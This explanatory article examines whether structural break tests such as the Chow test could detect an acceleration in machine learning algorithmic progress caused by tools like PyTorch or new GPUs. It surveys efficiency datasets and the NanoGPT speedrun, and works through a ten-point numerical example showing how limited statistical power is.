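# Can structural break tests detect whether machine learning tools sped up algorithmic progress?

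## What would a tool's effect look like in the data?

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods for training a model, as distinct from growth in the hardware and money used for training. As these methods improved, software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch automated work that researchers had once coded by hand, and chip makers released successive generations of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. One way to test whether these tools made the algorithms improve faster is a structural break test, which checks statistically whether the line describing a data series changes lastingly at some date.

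The question bears on how much AI systems now speed up AI research. In a poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without AI (*When AI builds itself*, June 2026). The company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. It is unclear how much such gains speed up progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that most existing data are benchmark scores, which may be a poor measure of productivity in a working laboratory. PyTorch and the GPU are useful comparisons because they are older cases of researchers getting much better tools, with data from before and after.

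### Efficiency, counted in doublings

Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as the fixed level. They calculated how many operations each later design needed to match AlexNet by multiplying the operations per training image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes required. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet.

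If the old method needs C₀ operations and the new one needs C, the gain in doublings is log₂(C₀/C). A 44-fold saving is about 5.5 doublings. Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time at 16 months, which is 12/16 = 0.75 doublings per year.

On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential progress is a straight line, so a bend in the line means that the rate of progress changed. On an ordinary scale, steady progress can seem to speed up or slow down, depending on what is plotted. If efficiency doubles each period, it runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and the curve seems to take off near its right-hand end. The compute requirement over the same kind of period runs 100, 50, 25, 12.5, which makes progress look as if it is slowing down.

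Rates of algorithmic progress differ by field. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8 months, which means efficiency doubles 1.5 times per year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 2.4 to 0.9 doublings per year.

Any such number includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the quantity as the compute saved through either one, and calls the usual name a bit of a misnomer for that reason. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the measured rate also depends on model size and the baseline method. Some inventions save a larger share of compute in large models than in small ones.

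### Operations, training time and cost

A tool can make training much faster without reducing the number of operations. The clearest example is FlashAttention, a rewritten kernel (a low-level program that runs on the GPU) for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Standard attention spends much of its time moving numbers between the GPU's slow and fast memory. The new kernel, introduced in *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), splits the work into blocks that fit in the fast memory and recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them. In one test configuration, the number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, while the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

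That is a gain of 2.5 doublings when measured in time, but a small loss when measured in operations. The effect on a whole training run is smaller and varies. Dao and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 three times faster than common implementations did, but beat the existing speed record for another model, BERT-large, by only 15%.

Dollar cost is a third measure, and even more things affect it. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to reach a higher level of image accuracy than AlexNet's fell tenfold over about four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of reaching that same level from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in much less time. This drop in cost reflects algorithmic gains, but also cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

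| What changes | Operations to reach the target | Training time | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better architecture or training method | Fall | Usually falls | Usually falls |
| Faster kernel | Unchanged, or up slightly | Falls | Falls |
| New GPU generation | Unchanged | Falls | Falls if arithmetic gets cheaper |
| Lower cloud prices | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
| Library that makes code easier to write | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

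The last row is a problem for detecting PyTorch's effect in the data. Much of what a library saves is researchers' working time, which none of these measures of a training run includes. Hernandez and Brown also ran most of their designs in PyTorch, including AlexNet, which dates from 2012, before PyTorch existed. Any effect PyTorch has on a program's speed therefore applies to old and new designs alike. They state that they leave out gains from better kernels, fuller GPU use and lower-precision arithmetic.

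The boundary is less clear in practice because an analyst who cannot count operations may infer them from training time, the chip's rated speed and an assumed level of use. A faster kernel shortens training time, so it can then be mistaken for an algorithmic saving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency by compute, but offers the training time needed to match GPT-2 as a simple proxy. The same caution applies to claims about AI systems. Anthropic reports that a recent Claude model made a small training program run about 52 times faster, but that figure does not show how many operations were saved.

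A tool affects a series counted in operations only indirectly, mainly through experiments. Faster training lets a laboratory try more ideas per month, and the ideas that work reduce the operations that the next model needs. Anthropic calls large-scale research progress "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments can run and how quickly. This is plausible, but it is an assertion by a company with an interest in the question. Cunningham and colleagues include the same link in their model, with computing power for experiments as one input to algorithmic progress. That computing power can also become a bottleneck. If researchers already spend their days waiting for experiments to finish, a library that halves the time it takes to write one will change little.

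Increasing scale is a second way that measured efficiency can rise. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026 whose author disclaims expertise, describes a thought experiment in which researchers adopt the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2018 and invent nothing afterwards. The transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. A common way of estimating efficiency would then show a further tenfold improvement, although no algorithm had changed. New GPUs make the larger models affordable, so they could steepen an efficiency series in this way without helping researchers find new ideas.

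A tool also may not help. A popular library makes some experiments easy but leaves others as hard as before. For example, Dao and colleagues remark that common interfaces such as PyTorch and TensorFlow did not give programmers the fine control over memory that their method required.

### A jump, a new slope, or a spurt

Tools could change the trend line in several ways. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, measured in doublings per year, and an upward one is an acceleration. A temporary speed-up starts out like an acceleration, then fades, leaving the line above its old trend but no steeper.

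Public-health researchers face the same choice when they evaluate a new law or vaccine, and their standard equation makes the terms exact. In the form that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) gave it, in a *Corrigendum to* their own earlier tutorial, it reads:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the outcome, here efficiency in doublings. T is time, T₀ is the date of the change, and X is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The old rate is β₁, the level shift is β₂ and the slope change is β₃. The correction replaced T with T − T₀ in the last term. With plain T, β₂ is the gap between the old and new trends projected back to the start of the series, which can be large even when there was no jump at T₀. A temporary speed-up needs extra terms, because the slope has to change twice.

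The transformer is a fair example of a level shift. Epoch AI credits it with almost two years of progress, which is nearly three doublings at 1.5 doublings per year. If its advantage grows with scale, part of that gain would appear as a steeper slope. The transformer is an algorithm, not a tool, but it makes a tool's effect harder to identify, because a break around its arrival in 2017 could be caused by the transformer as easily as by any library in use at the time.

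For tools, a temporary speed-up is a better first guess than a lasting acceleration. The reason lies in a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, from which Cunningham and colleagues start. In it the growth rate of efficiency A depends on research effort L as

growth rate = L^λ / A^β

where λ and β are positive constants. More effort raises the rate, and past success lowers it, because the easy improvements go first. Suppose that a tool doubles the effective effort of every researcher, once, while other growth in effort is just enough to sustain the old rate of 0.75 doublings per year. With λ and β both set to 1 for illustration, the rate leaps to 1.5. Efficiency then climbs faster, the remaining improvements get harder sooner, and after 16 months the rate is down to 1.0. In the end it settles back to 0.75, and the tool has contributed one extra doubling in total. A smaller β makes the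 spurt last longer and the total gain larger. A lasting acceleration needs something more, such as a tool that itself keeps improving at a faster pace than earlier tools did.

PyTorch and TensorFlow fit this pattern reasonably well. They automatically calculate the derivatives that training requires, so a researcher can change a network's design without working out new formulas by hand. That probably made many neglected ideas practical to try. Working through them would produce a spurt of progress, although a library that also drew many more people into the field each year could sustain a higher slope.

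A new GPU generation multiplies the number of experiments researchers can run on the same budget, but earlier generations did too, so the slope of the existing trend already includes their contribution. The slope would change only if a new generation brought an unusually large improvement or arrived unusually early.

Kernel speedups are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a kernel uses 50% of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed. They add that if a tool improves only one part of the training process, the other parts soon become the bottleneck. If two parts use equal amounts of compute, removing one entirely halves the total, which is only one doubling of efficiency.

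AI systems may differ from all of these because better algorithms make better AI systems, which can then help find more algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate whether this loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They conclude that it is not yet, but seems to be getting stronger.

An analyst should choose one of these shapes before looking at the series. Choosing the shape after seeing the data makes the analyst more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*).

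### Why "no break found" can mean very little

The ten-point example is a series of ten invented annual efficiency estimates. Halfway through, the true rate of progress rises from 0.75 to 1.5 doublings per year, and each estimate is too high or too low by about 0.5 doublings. One year after the change, the series is 0.75 doublings above the old trend, which is not much more than the error in a single estimate. By the tenth point, the gap is at least three doublings, or a factor of eight.

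A computer can simulate 1,000 such series with no change of rate, each with fresh noise, and apply a break test to each. If the test signals a break in 50 of them, its false positive rate is 5%, the conventional limit. The computer then simulates 1,000 series in which the rate doubles. If the test signals a break in 400 of these (an invented figure), its power against a change of that size is 40%. Power rises with the size of the change. The minimum detectable acceleration is the smallest slope change that the test detects with 80% power, or in 800 of 1,000 series, at a 5% false positive rate.

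These figures determine how much a negative result should change a reader's beliefs. A reader might initially think a tool was equally likely to have doubled the rate of progress or done nothing. A test with 30% power finds no break 70% of the time if the tool worked and 95% of the time if it did not, so a negative result lowers the probability that the tool worked only from 50% to 42%. With 80% power, the probability would fall to 17%. A reader who does not know the power cannot tell which case applies, so "we found no break" gives them almost no reason to believe that the tool had no effect.

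Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that studies with few time points or small expected effects may lack power. Neither was much of a concern in their own example, a study of Italy's ban on smoking in public places. They had 59 monthly counts of between 600 and 1,100 hospital admissions, knew the exact day the ban began, and could detect an 11% fall in the admission rate. On the scale used here, 11% is about 0.16 doublings, a third of the noise in a single point of the ten-point example. By comparison, Hernandez and Brown's list of designs that set a new efficiency record has only six entries for seven years, counting AlexNet.

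## How many data points are there, and how noisy are they?

### Six records in seven years

The six record-setters come from a set of 16 image classifiers for which Hernandez and Brown calculated the compute needed to match AlexNet. The other ten set no record. Two of them, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet did. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet but takes more compute to reach any accuracy that both reach.

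| Record-setter | Year | Saving over AlexNet | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 3.5 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21 | 4.4 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 4.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44 | 5.5 |

A straight line through these points, dated by calendar year, rises 0.74 doublings per year, which agrees with the published doubling time of 16 months. The scatter (the standard deviation of the points around the line) is about 0.4 doublings. For all 16 classifiers, the slope is similar, at 0.84, but the scatter is about 1.0. Keeping only the record-setters therefore removes more than half of the scatter and ten of the 16 points.

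If the errors are independent, six points are enough to estimate the average rate to within about 0.2 doublings per year. But a break test needs a rate on each side of the proposed break date. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and the data include no records from 2015 or 2016, so the earlier rate has to be estimated from AlexNet and GoogLeNet alone. A line fits any two points exactly, so fitting one to these two gives no estimate of the noise in the early data.

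Hernandez and Brown's comparisons for other tasks also have only two data points each, one at the start and one at the end. A transformer from 2017 needed 61 times less compute than a translation model from 2014 to reach the same quality, which is about two doublings of efficiency per year. OpenAI retrained its agent for the video game Dota 2 with five times less compute after two months, which is a doubling every 25 days.

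Scatter also understates measurement error, because one decision by the analyst can move many points together. The clearest case is the learning rate, which controls how far training adjusts a network at each step. Standard settings cut it tenfold at fixed times, and many of the designs reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass through the data, when the first cut took effect. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for every design except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, or one to two doublings, without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

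The AlexNet baseline is uncertain too. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. The difference is 0.55 doublings, slightly more than the noise in one point of the ten-point example.

### Fitting one rate to many models

Fitting an equation to every model, not just record-setting ones, avoids discarding most of the data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for image classifiers from 2012 onwards in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They extended an earlier collection and give its size as 124 models, but it is unclear whether that includes the models they added. They took at most three models from each source paper.

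They used results as originally published, because rerunning an old design on current software can make it look better than it was. They also left out designs that an automated search produced. That rule would exclude EfficientNet, the last record-setter in the table above.

Their equation predicts accuracy from effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow with the calendar year. For compute, it reads:

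C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

The year term measures how much better a model does because it is newer, and the compute term measures how much better it does because it is larger. Efficiency's doubling time is the number of years that adds as much to C as doubling compute does, or log 2 × α_compute / α_year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it at 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent to 1.3 doublings per year, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.4. The rate in the ten-point example could double and then nearly double again and still be within this interval.

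Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of scatter. The noise term has a standard deviation of about 0.115 in the log-odds of accuracy. For a model like AlexNet, doubling the compute raises the log-odds by about 0.08, so one standard deviation of noise matches the effect of about 1.5 doublings. For later models it matches more doublings, because in the fitted equation extra compute improves their accuracy less.

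Some of this noise probably comes from the compute figures, since most papers do not report how much compute their training runs used. When Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer the number of operations from training time, they often assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If a team achieved 60%, the estimate is half the true value.

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress. Estimating efficiency separately for each year would have let the rate vary, but they had too few models, mostly from the later years, so the estimates would have been too noisy. They warn against concluding that the pace was constant, because their data are not good enough to test this reliably.

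Using fewer models and a fixed accuracy target does not solve the problem, because the measured rate depends on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months. The halving time is 5.4 months for 84% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%, or about 18 halvings per year. Early designs would need enormous compute to reach the harder targets, so almost any later design looks like a huge improvement.

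The main historical source for language models is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which produced Epoch AI's estimate that compute requirements halve about every 8 months. Its dataset covers more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and uses their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, on three standard collections of text. Only 231 models had the necessary score, date, size and amount of training data. Limiting each source paper to three models removed about 50 more, leaving roughly 180, with few from before 2017.

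Their preferred equation gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 1.4 doublings per year, with a range from 0.8 to 2.7. But this interval assumes that the equation is right, and they had tried around 90 variants. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave almost the same central estimate, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

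The headline interval widened from 5–14 months to about 2–22 months when Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, though the central estimate stayed the same. The interval widened even though the confidence level dropped from 95% to 90%, which alone should have narrowed it. With a doubling time of 2 months, efficiency grows 64-fold per year, and with one of 22 months it grows by less than 50%.

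Individual models are noisy here as well. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues predicted each model's log perplexity from all the other models, they were typically off by about 0.22. At the level of GPT-2, doubling the compute lowers log perplexity by about 0.1, so the typical error is equivalent to roughly 2 doublings. Averaging over many models reduces this noise. If 180 models were spread evenly over 12 years, there would be 15 per year, and if their errors were independent, the error in each year's average would be 2/√15, or about 0.5 doublings, the same as in the ten-point example. In practice, the early years would be noisier because they have fewer models.

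The estimate becomes much less precise when the data are divided. Fitting the equation to only the 127 models that are not transformers gave a doubling time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time would mean that algorithms were getting worse. A break test also has to divide the data, by date, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call their own check for a change of rate under-powered.

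The rate of progress was also estimated directly from models that performed about equally well. Models at the level of Megatron-LM, an early large transformer, gave a doubling time of 14.9 months, or 0.8 doublings per year. Models at the level of GPT-2 gave 5.9 months (2.0 per year), and those at the level of Gopher, a larger model from 2021, gave 6.9 months (1.7 per year). The fastest rate is 2.5 times the slowest, a bigger difference than the twofold speedup that a break test would be meant to detect.

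### Why newer estimates run from 1 to 50 times a year

Recent language models are hard to track over time on any one benchmark, because the best models soon score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale to get around this. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its main analysis covers models from 2023 onwards.

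In their equation, a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model scores 50%. Models scored on several of the same benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. On the resulting scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

Turning capability into efficiency requires another equation:

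C = k log F + b

C is capability and F is training compute. The slope k is the capability gained from a given increase in compute, and b is the part of capability that compute does not explain, which Ho, Denain and colleagues take as the quality of the algorithms. Developers increased compute and improved algorithms at the same time, so a simple fit cannot reliably separate the two contributions.

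Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore first estimated k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in size, so that any difference in capability should come from compute. They then used this k to calculate b for every other model, and measured how quickly b rose among models at the frontier of capability. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

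The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Compute efficiency doubled about 2.6 times per year, compared with 1.4 times in the older language-model data.

Only three families had enough data for the first step: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, all from Meta, with four models each. These 12 models are used to estimate how compute translates into capability for every other model, and the three families give different estimates.

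| Family used for k | k | Yearly saving in compute | 95% interval | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 | 4.3 |

Such a modest difference in k has a large effect because the saving can also be written, in logarithms, as

yearly saving = (growth in C) / k − growth in log F

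With a smaller k, the same gain in capability would have required a larger increase in compute. The actual growth in compute stays the same, so the whole difference counts as algorithmic progress. Converting from logarithms to a multiple per year widens the gap between estimates further.

Together, the three intervals run from 1 to 50 times a year, or 0 to 5.6 doublings, where the low end means no algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the range would be 1 to 10 times a year.

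An error in k is a particular problem for break tests. If k is too low, the calculation subtracts too little for compute, and some of the benefit of larger training runs is counted in b. A year in which developers increased compute unusually fast would then look like a year of faster algorithmic progress.

The estimate also depends on how the same data are analysed. When Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute, they got 0.22 and a saving of 2.7 times a year. They expect this k to be too high, because newer models also have better algorithms. A single regression on compute and release date gave a saving of about 20 times a year. Tracking the models with the highest b, instead of those with the highest capability, raised the main estimate from 6 to 9 times a year.

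They also checked their results without k by sorting models into overlapping bands of similar capability. In each band, they looked for later models that needed less compute than any before them, and fitted a line if they found at least three. Ten bands qualified, with 6 to 12 models in each. The estimated gains in compute efficiency ranged from 2× to 400× per year (1 to 8.6 doublings), with a median of about 10×.

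Short gaps between releases are one reason to distrust such matches. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, per year. The reduction more likely reflects a difference between the two companies than a month of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider the matched estimates less reliable than those from the two-step method.

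### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids many of these problems by holding the task fixed. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error on web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified every record in the main track from May 2024 to March 2026. The 77 records came from 36 contributors, and the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

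That is a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or 2.7 doublings per year. On average, a new record came every nine days and cut the time by about 4%. No other series has points this close together. Every entry also meets the same target on the same type of machine, so an analyst does not have to guess at compute or match models of similar quality.

The series measures time in minutes rather than the number of operations, so it directly shows the effect of some software tools. One record came from upgrading to a new version of PyTorch. Another contributor gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention code. A new GPU generation cannot speed up the entries themselves, because the hardware is fixed.

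The main weakness is that the contest partly measures how quickly people applied existing ideas. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7 (2.7 doublings), adapted techniques for a factor of 3.0 (1.6 doublings), and ideas invented in the speedrun for only 1.6 (0.7 doublings). Early contributors mostly updated the code with published research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

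The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the starting date. METR cites two analyses that start from the original training of GPT-2 in 2019 and put the gain in operations at about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or roughly 0.7 doublings. Over seven years, that compounds to between 27 and 41 times, about the same total as the speedrun's 31 times in 22 months. Joining a slow pre-2024 series to the speedrun would produce a sharp acceleration, but much of it might only reflect the start of the contest.

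Each of the 77 records improves on the code before it, so they are not independent measurements of the field. Failed attempts are also missing from the data. METR adds that a model with 124 million parameters may benefit from different ideas than one with 100 billion, so these gains may not carry over to the largest systems.

### The series compared

Only the image-classifier records and the speedrun are series of dated efficiency values. The large datasets contain more models, but their published results are average rates over the whole period. To look for a break in these datasets, an analyst has to include one in the fitted equation or first calculate each model's efficiency.

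A break is somewhat easier to detect in the ten-point example than in the real data. The example is about as noisy as the six image-classifier records, but it has four more points, and all its points are evenly spaced. In the table, "unknown" means that the number can't be determined from the published figures, and brackets show 95% intervals unless marked otherwise.

| Series | Years | Points | Frontier points | Doublings per year | Scatter in doublings |
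|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 2012–2019 | 16 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.4 for records, 1.0 for all |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | 2012–2022 | 124 | Unknown | 1.3 (0.5 to 3.4) | About 1.5 near AlexNet, more for later models |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, first version | 2012–2023 | 231, about 180 in the main fit | Unknown | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.7) | About 2 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, NeurIPS version | 2012–2023 | Over 200 | Unknown | 1.5 (0.5 to 6; 90% interval) | Unknown |
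| Ho, Denain and colleagues, two-step method | 2023–2025 | 179, not all with known compute | Unknown | 2.6 (0 to 5.6 across three values of k) | Unknown |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, matched models | 2023–2025 | 6 to 12 per band | At least 3 per band | 1 to 8.6 across bands | Unknown |
| NanoGPT speedrun, in training time | 2024–2026 | 77 | 77 | 2.7 | Unknown |
| Ten-point example (invented) | 10 years | 10 | Not applicable | 0.75, then 1.5 | 0.5 |

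## How does a test work when the date is known in advance?

Analysts who choose a date, such as the release of TensorFlow, before looking at the data usually use the Chow test. It compares how well the series is fitted by one straight line and by two, one before the date and one after. Statisticians had compared fits in this way since the 1920s. According to Hansen (1992), the economist Gregory Chow seems to have been the first to use the method to check whether a relationship stays stable over time, in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960).

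### One line or two

A residual is the vertical distance between a data point and the fitted line. Squaring the residuals and adding them up gives the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is smaller when the line fits better.

The analyst first fits one line to all the points, which gives RSS pooled. Fitting separate lines to the points before and after the date then gives RSS₁ and RSS₂. The test statistic is

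F = [(RSS pooled − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2k)]

where n is the number of points and k is the number of coefficients in each line. A straight line has two, its level and its slope.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because both could follow the pooled line. The test therefore measures whether they fit better by more than noise would explain. The numerator of F is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. Without a break, F is usually around 1. The analyst reports a break if F is above a critical value that it would exceed only 5% of the time from noise alone.

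The public-health equation for level shifts and slope changes can be used for the same test. If there was no break, β₂ and β₃ are both zero, and testing them jointly gives the same F. In *Computing the Chow statistic*, a guide for users of the Stata statistics program, Gould applies both methods to 180 simulated observations and gets an F of 5.01 each time.

### The ten-point example in full

Suppose a tool came out midway between years 4 and 5 of the ten-point example, and the analyst chose this date in advance. The table gives the data and the residuals, both in doublings.

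| Year | Efficiency | Residual from one line | Residual from two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.13 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.1 | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 2.7 | −1.06 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 4.5 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 5.0 | −0.97 | −0.67 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 0.31 | −0.42 |

The single line rises 1.11 doublings per year. It is too high in the middle of the series and mostly too low towards the ends, as expected when a straight line is fitted to data that bend upwards. Its RSS is 5.12.

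With two lines, the slope is 0.66 doublings per year before the break and 1.45 after it, close to the true rates of 0.75 and 1.5. RSS₁ is 0.684 and RSS₂ is 1.243, which add up to 1.927. The test statistic is therefore

F = [(5.12 − 1.927) / 2] / [1.927 / 6] = 1.596 / 0.321 = 4.97

The critical value is 5.14, so the test does not detect a break, even though the rate of progress did double and the estimated slopes show this quite accurately.

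The test narrowly misses the break, because noise would produce an F this large 5.3% of the time if there were no break, and the limit is 5%. If the last estimate had been 9.7 instead of 9.6, F would have been 5.43 and the test would have found the break. That change of 0.1 doublings is much smaller than the typical error in each estimate, about 0.5.

### What the test assumes

The 5% false positive rate holds only if the analyst chose the date independently of the data. Hansen gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists believe it slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards, so they chose the date by looking at the data, and a standard test at 1974 proves nothing. The same applies to an analyst who notices that efficiency rose faster after 2016, looks for a cause, and settles on TensorFlow. Using a public release date does not fix this if the analyst picked the release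 to match the data. If the date comes from the data, the test needs higher critical values.

A small change to the date can reverse the test's result. An example in the documentation for MathWorks' *chowtest*, a MATLAB function, tests whether the Second World War changed American demand for food. The data are annual and skip 1942 to 1947, which leaves 30 observations. With the break placed after 1941, F is 5.54, above the critical value of 3.01. Moving only the 1948 observation to the earlier group reduces F to 1.29. An analyst free to choose between the two dates could have reported either result.

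A date chosen independently of the data can still be wrong. McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, found that tests for breaks in level have more power the closer the chosen date is to the true one. This is a concern for software because researchers take time to adopt it.

The test also assumes that the errors are independent. If one unusually high estimate tends to follow another, chance alone can make the trend appear to change.

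A third assumption is that the noise is equally large before and after the break. In the ten-point example, the estimated noise is 0.48 doublings before the break and 0.64 after it. With only five points on each side, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from these data whether the assumption holds. The assumption is doubtful for real efficiency data, because the early years tend to be noisier.

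Hansen's 2012 lecture slides, *Structural Breaks*, recommend a related test, the Wald test, which allows the noise to differ before and after the break. However, its usual critical values assume many observations on both sides. The F test has exact critical values for small samples, but only if the errors are normally distributed, and ten points are too few to check that properly.

Even when all these assumptions hold, finding a break does not identify its cause. Estima's *Structural Stability/Constancy Tests*, part of the manual for another statistics program, points out that a positive result means only that the original model was not stable.

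### Testing the slope alone

The Chow test looks for any change in level or slope. An analyst who expects only an acceleration can test the slope change by itself, and still let the level shift freely. This means dividing the difference between the two slopes by its standard error, the typical size of the error in that difference:

t = (1.45 − 0.66) / √[0.321 × (1/10 + 1/10)] = 0.79 / 0.253 = 3.12

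The 0.321 is the same noise variance as before. Each 10 is the sum of squared distances of the five years from their midpoint, and a larger sum makes the slope estimate more precise. The critical value is 2.45, so this test does find the break. Noise alone would give a slope difference this large only about 2% of the time.

The data and the two fitted lines are the same in both tests. The results differ because the Chow test also has to allow for a jump. Moving from one line to two reduces the RSS by 3.19, of which the slope change accounts for 3.12 and the jump for only 0.07. The Chow test divides this total by two because it has two extra coefficients to pay for. With evenly spaced points and a break exactly in the middle, F is just the average of the squared t values for slope and level:

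F = (9.72 + 0.22) / 2 = 4.97

On the same squared scale, the slope's result of 9.72 is well above its own critical value of 5.99. The Chow test averages that result with the near-zero one for the level, which brings it below the Chow test's critical value. Testing the slope alone has more power here because the level did not change.

This advantage disappears if the analyst tests the wrong coefficient. In MathWorks' food example, a test that lets all three coefficients change detects a shift in food demand, with an F of 5.54 against a critical value of 3.01. Separate tests of the price and income coefficients miss it, with F values of 0.0001 and 2.82 against a critical value of 4.26. Similarly, a test for a change in slope is a poor way to look for a tool that causes a single jump in efficiency.

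Running the Chow test first and falling back on the slope test if it finds nothing raises the false positive rate, because each extra test gives noise another chance to look like a break. If the rate of progress never changed and the noise is independent and normal, an analyst who does this with ten-point series will report a break in about 7% of them. Adding a test for a jump alone raises the figure to about 9%, nearly twice the stated 5%. The slope test in this example is valid only if the analyst committed to it before seeing the Chow result. Otherwise, the result to report is the Chow statistic of 4.97, which falls short of the critical value of 5.14.

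Some researchers with short series choose the break date and the equation in advance. *Health system development and utilisation in Kuwait, 2011–2022* measures the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on annual health data. Its protocol specified the equation and a single break between 2019 and 2020, to avoid overfitting. This prevents the researchers from choosing a favourable result, but it doesn't make the data more informative, because the line after the break still depends on only three annual values.

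### Two lines that must meet

Separate lines can leave a gap at the break. In the ten-point example, the second line starts 0.35 doublings above the end of the first. A tool that helps researchers find improvements faster should not cause a jump on the day it comes out, so an analyst may prefer a line that bends without breaking. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that leaving out the level-shift term from their equation gives a model with only a slope change:

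Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₃(T − T₀)X

This is a kink regression. The last term is zero before T₀ and grows steadily from there, so the two lines meet at T₀. The test is whether β₃ differs from zero.

With the kink at year 4.5, the fitted rates are 0.71 and 1.50 doublings per year. The estimated change is 0.79, the same as with separate lines, because the break falls in the exact middle of evenly spaced data. The t-statistic is 3.31 against a critical value of 2.36. The test is slightly stronger because it has one fewer coefficient to estimate.

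Forcing the lines to meet improves precision more when the break is off-centre. With seven points before the break and three after it, this constraint reduces the standard error of the slope change by about a fifth.

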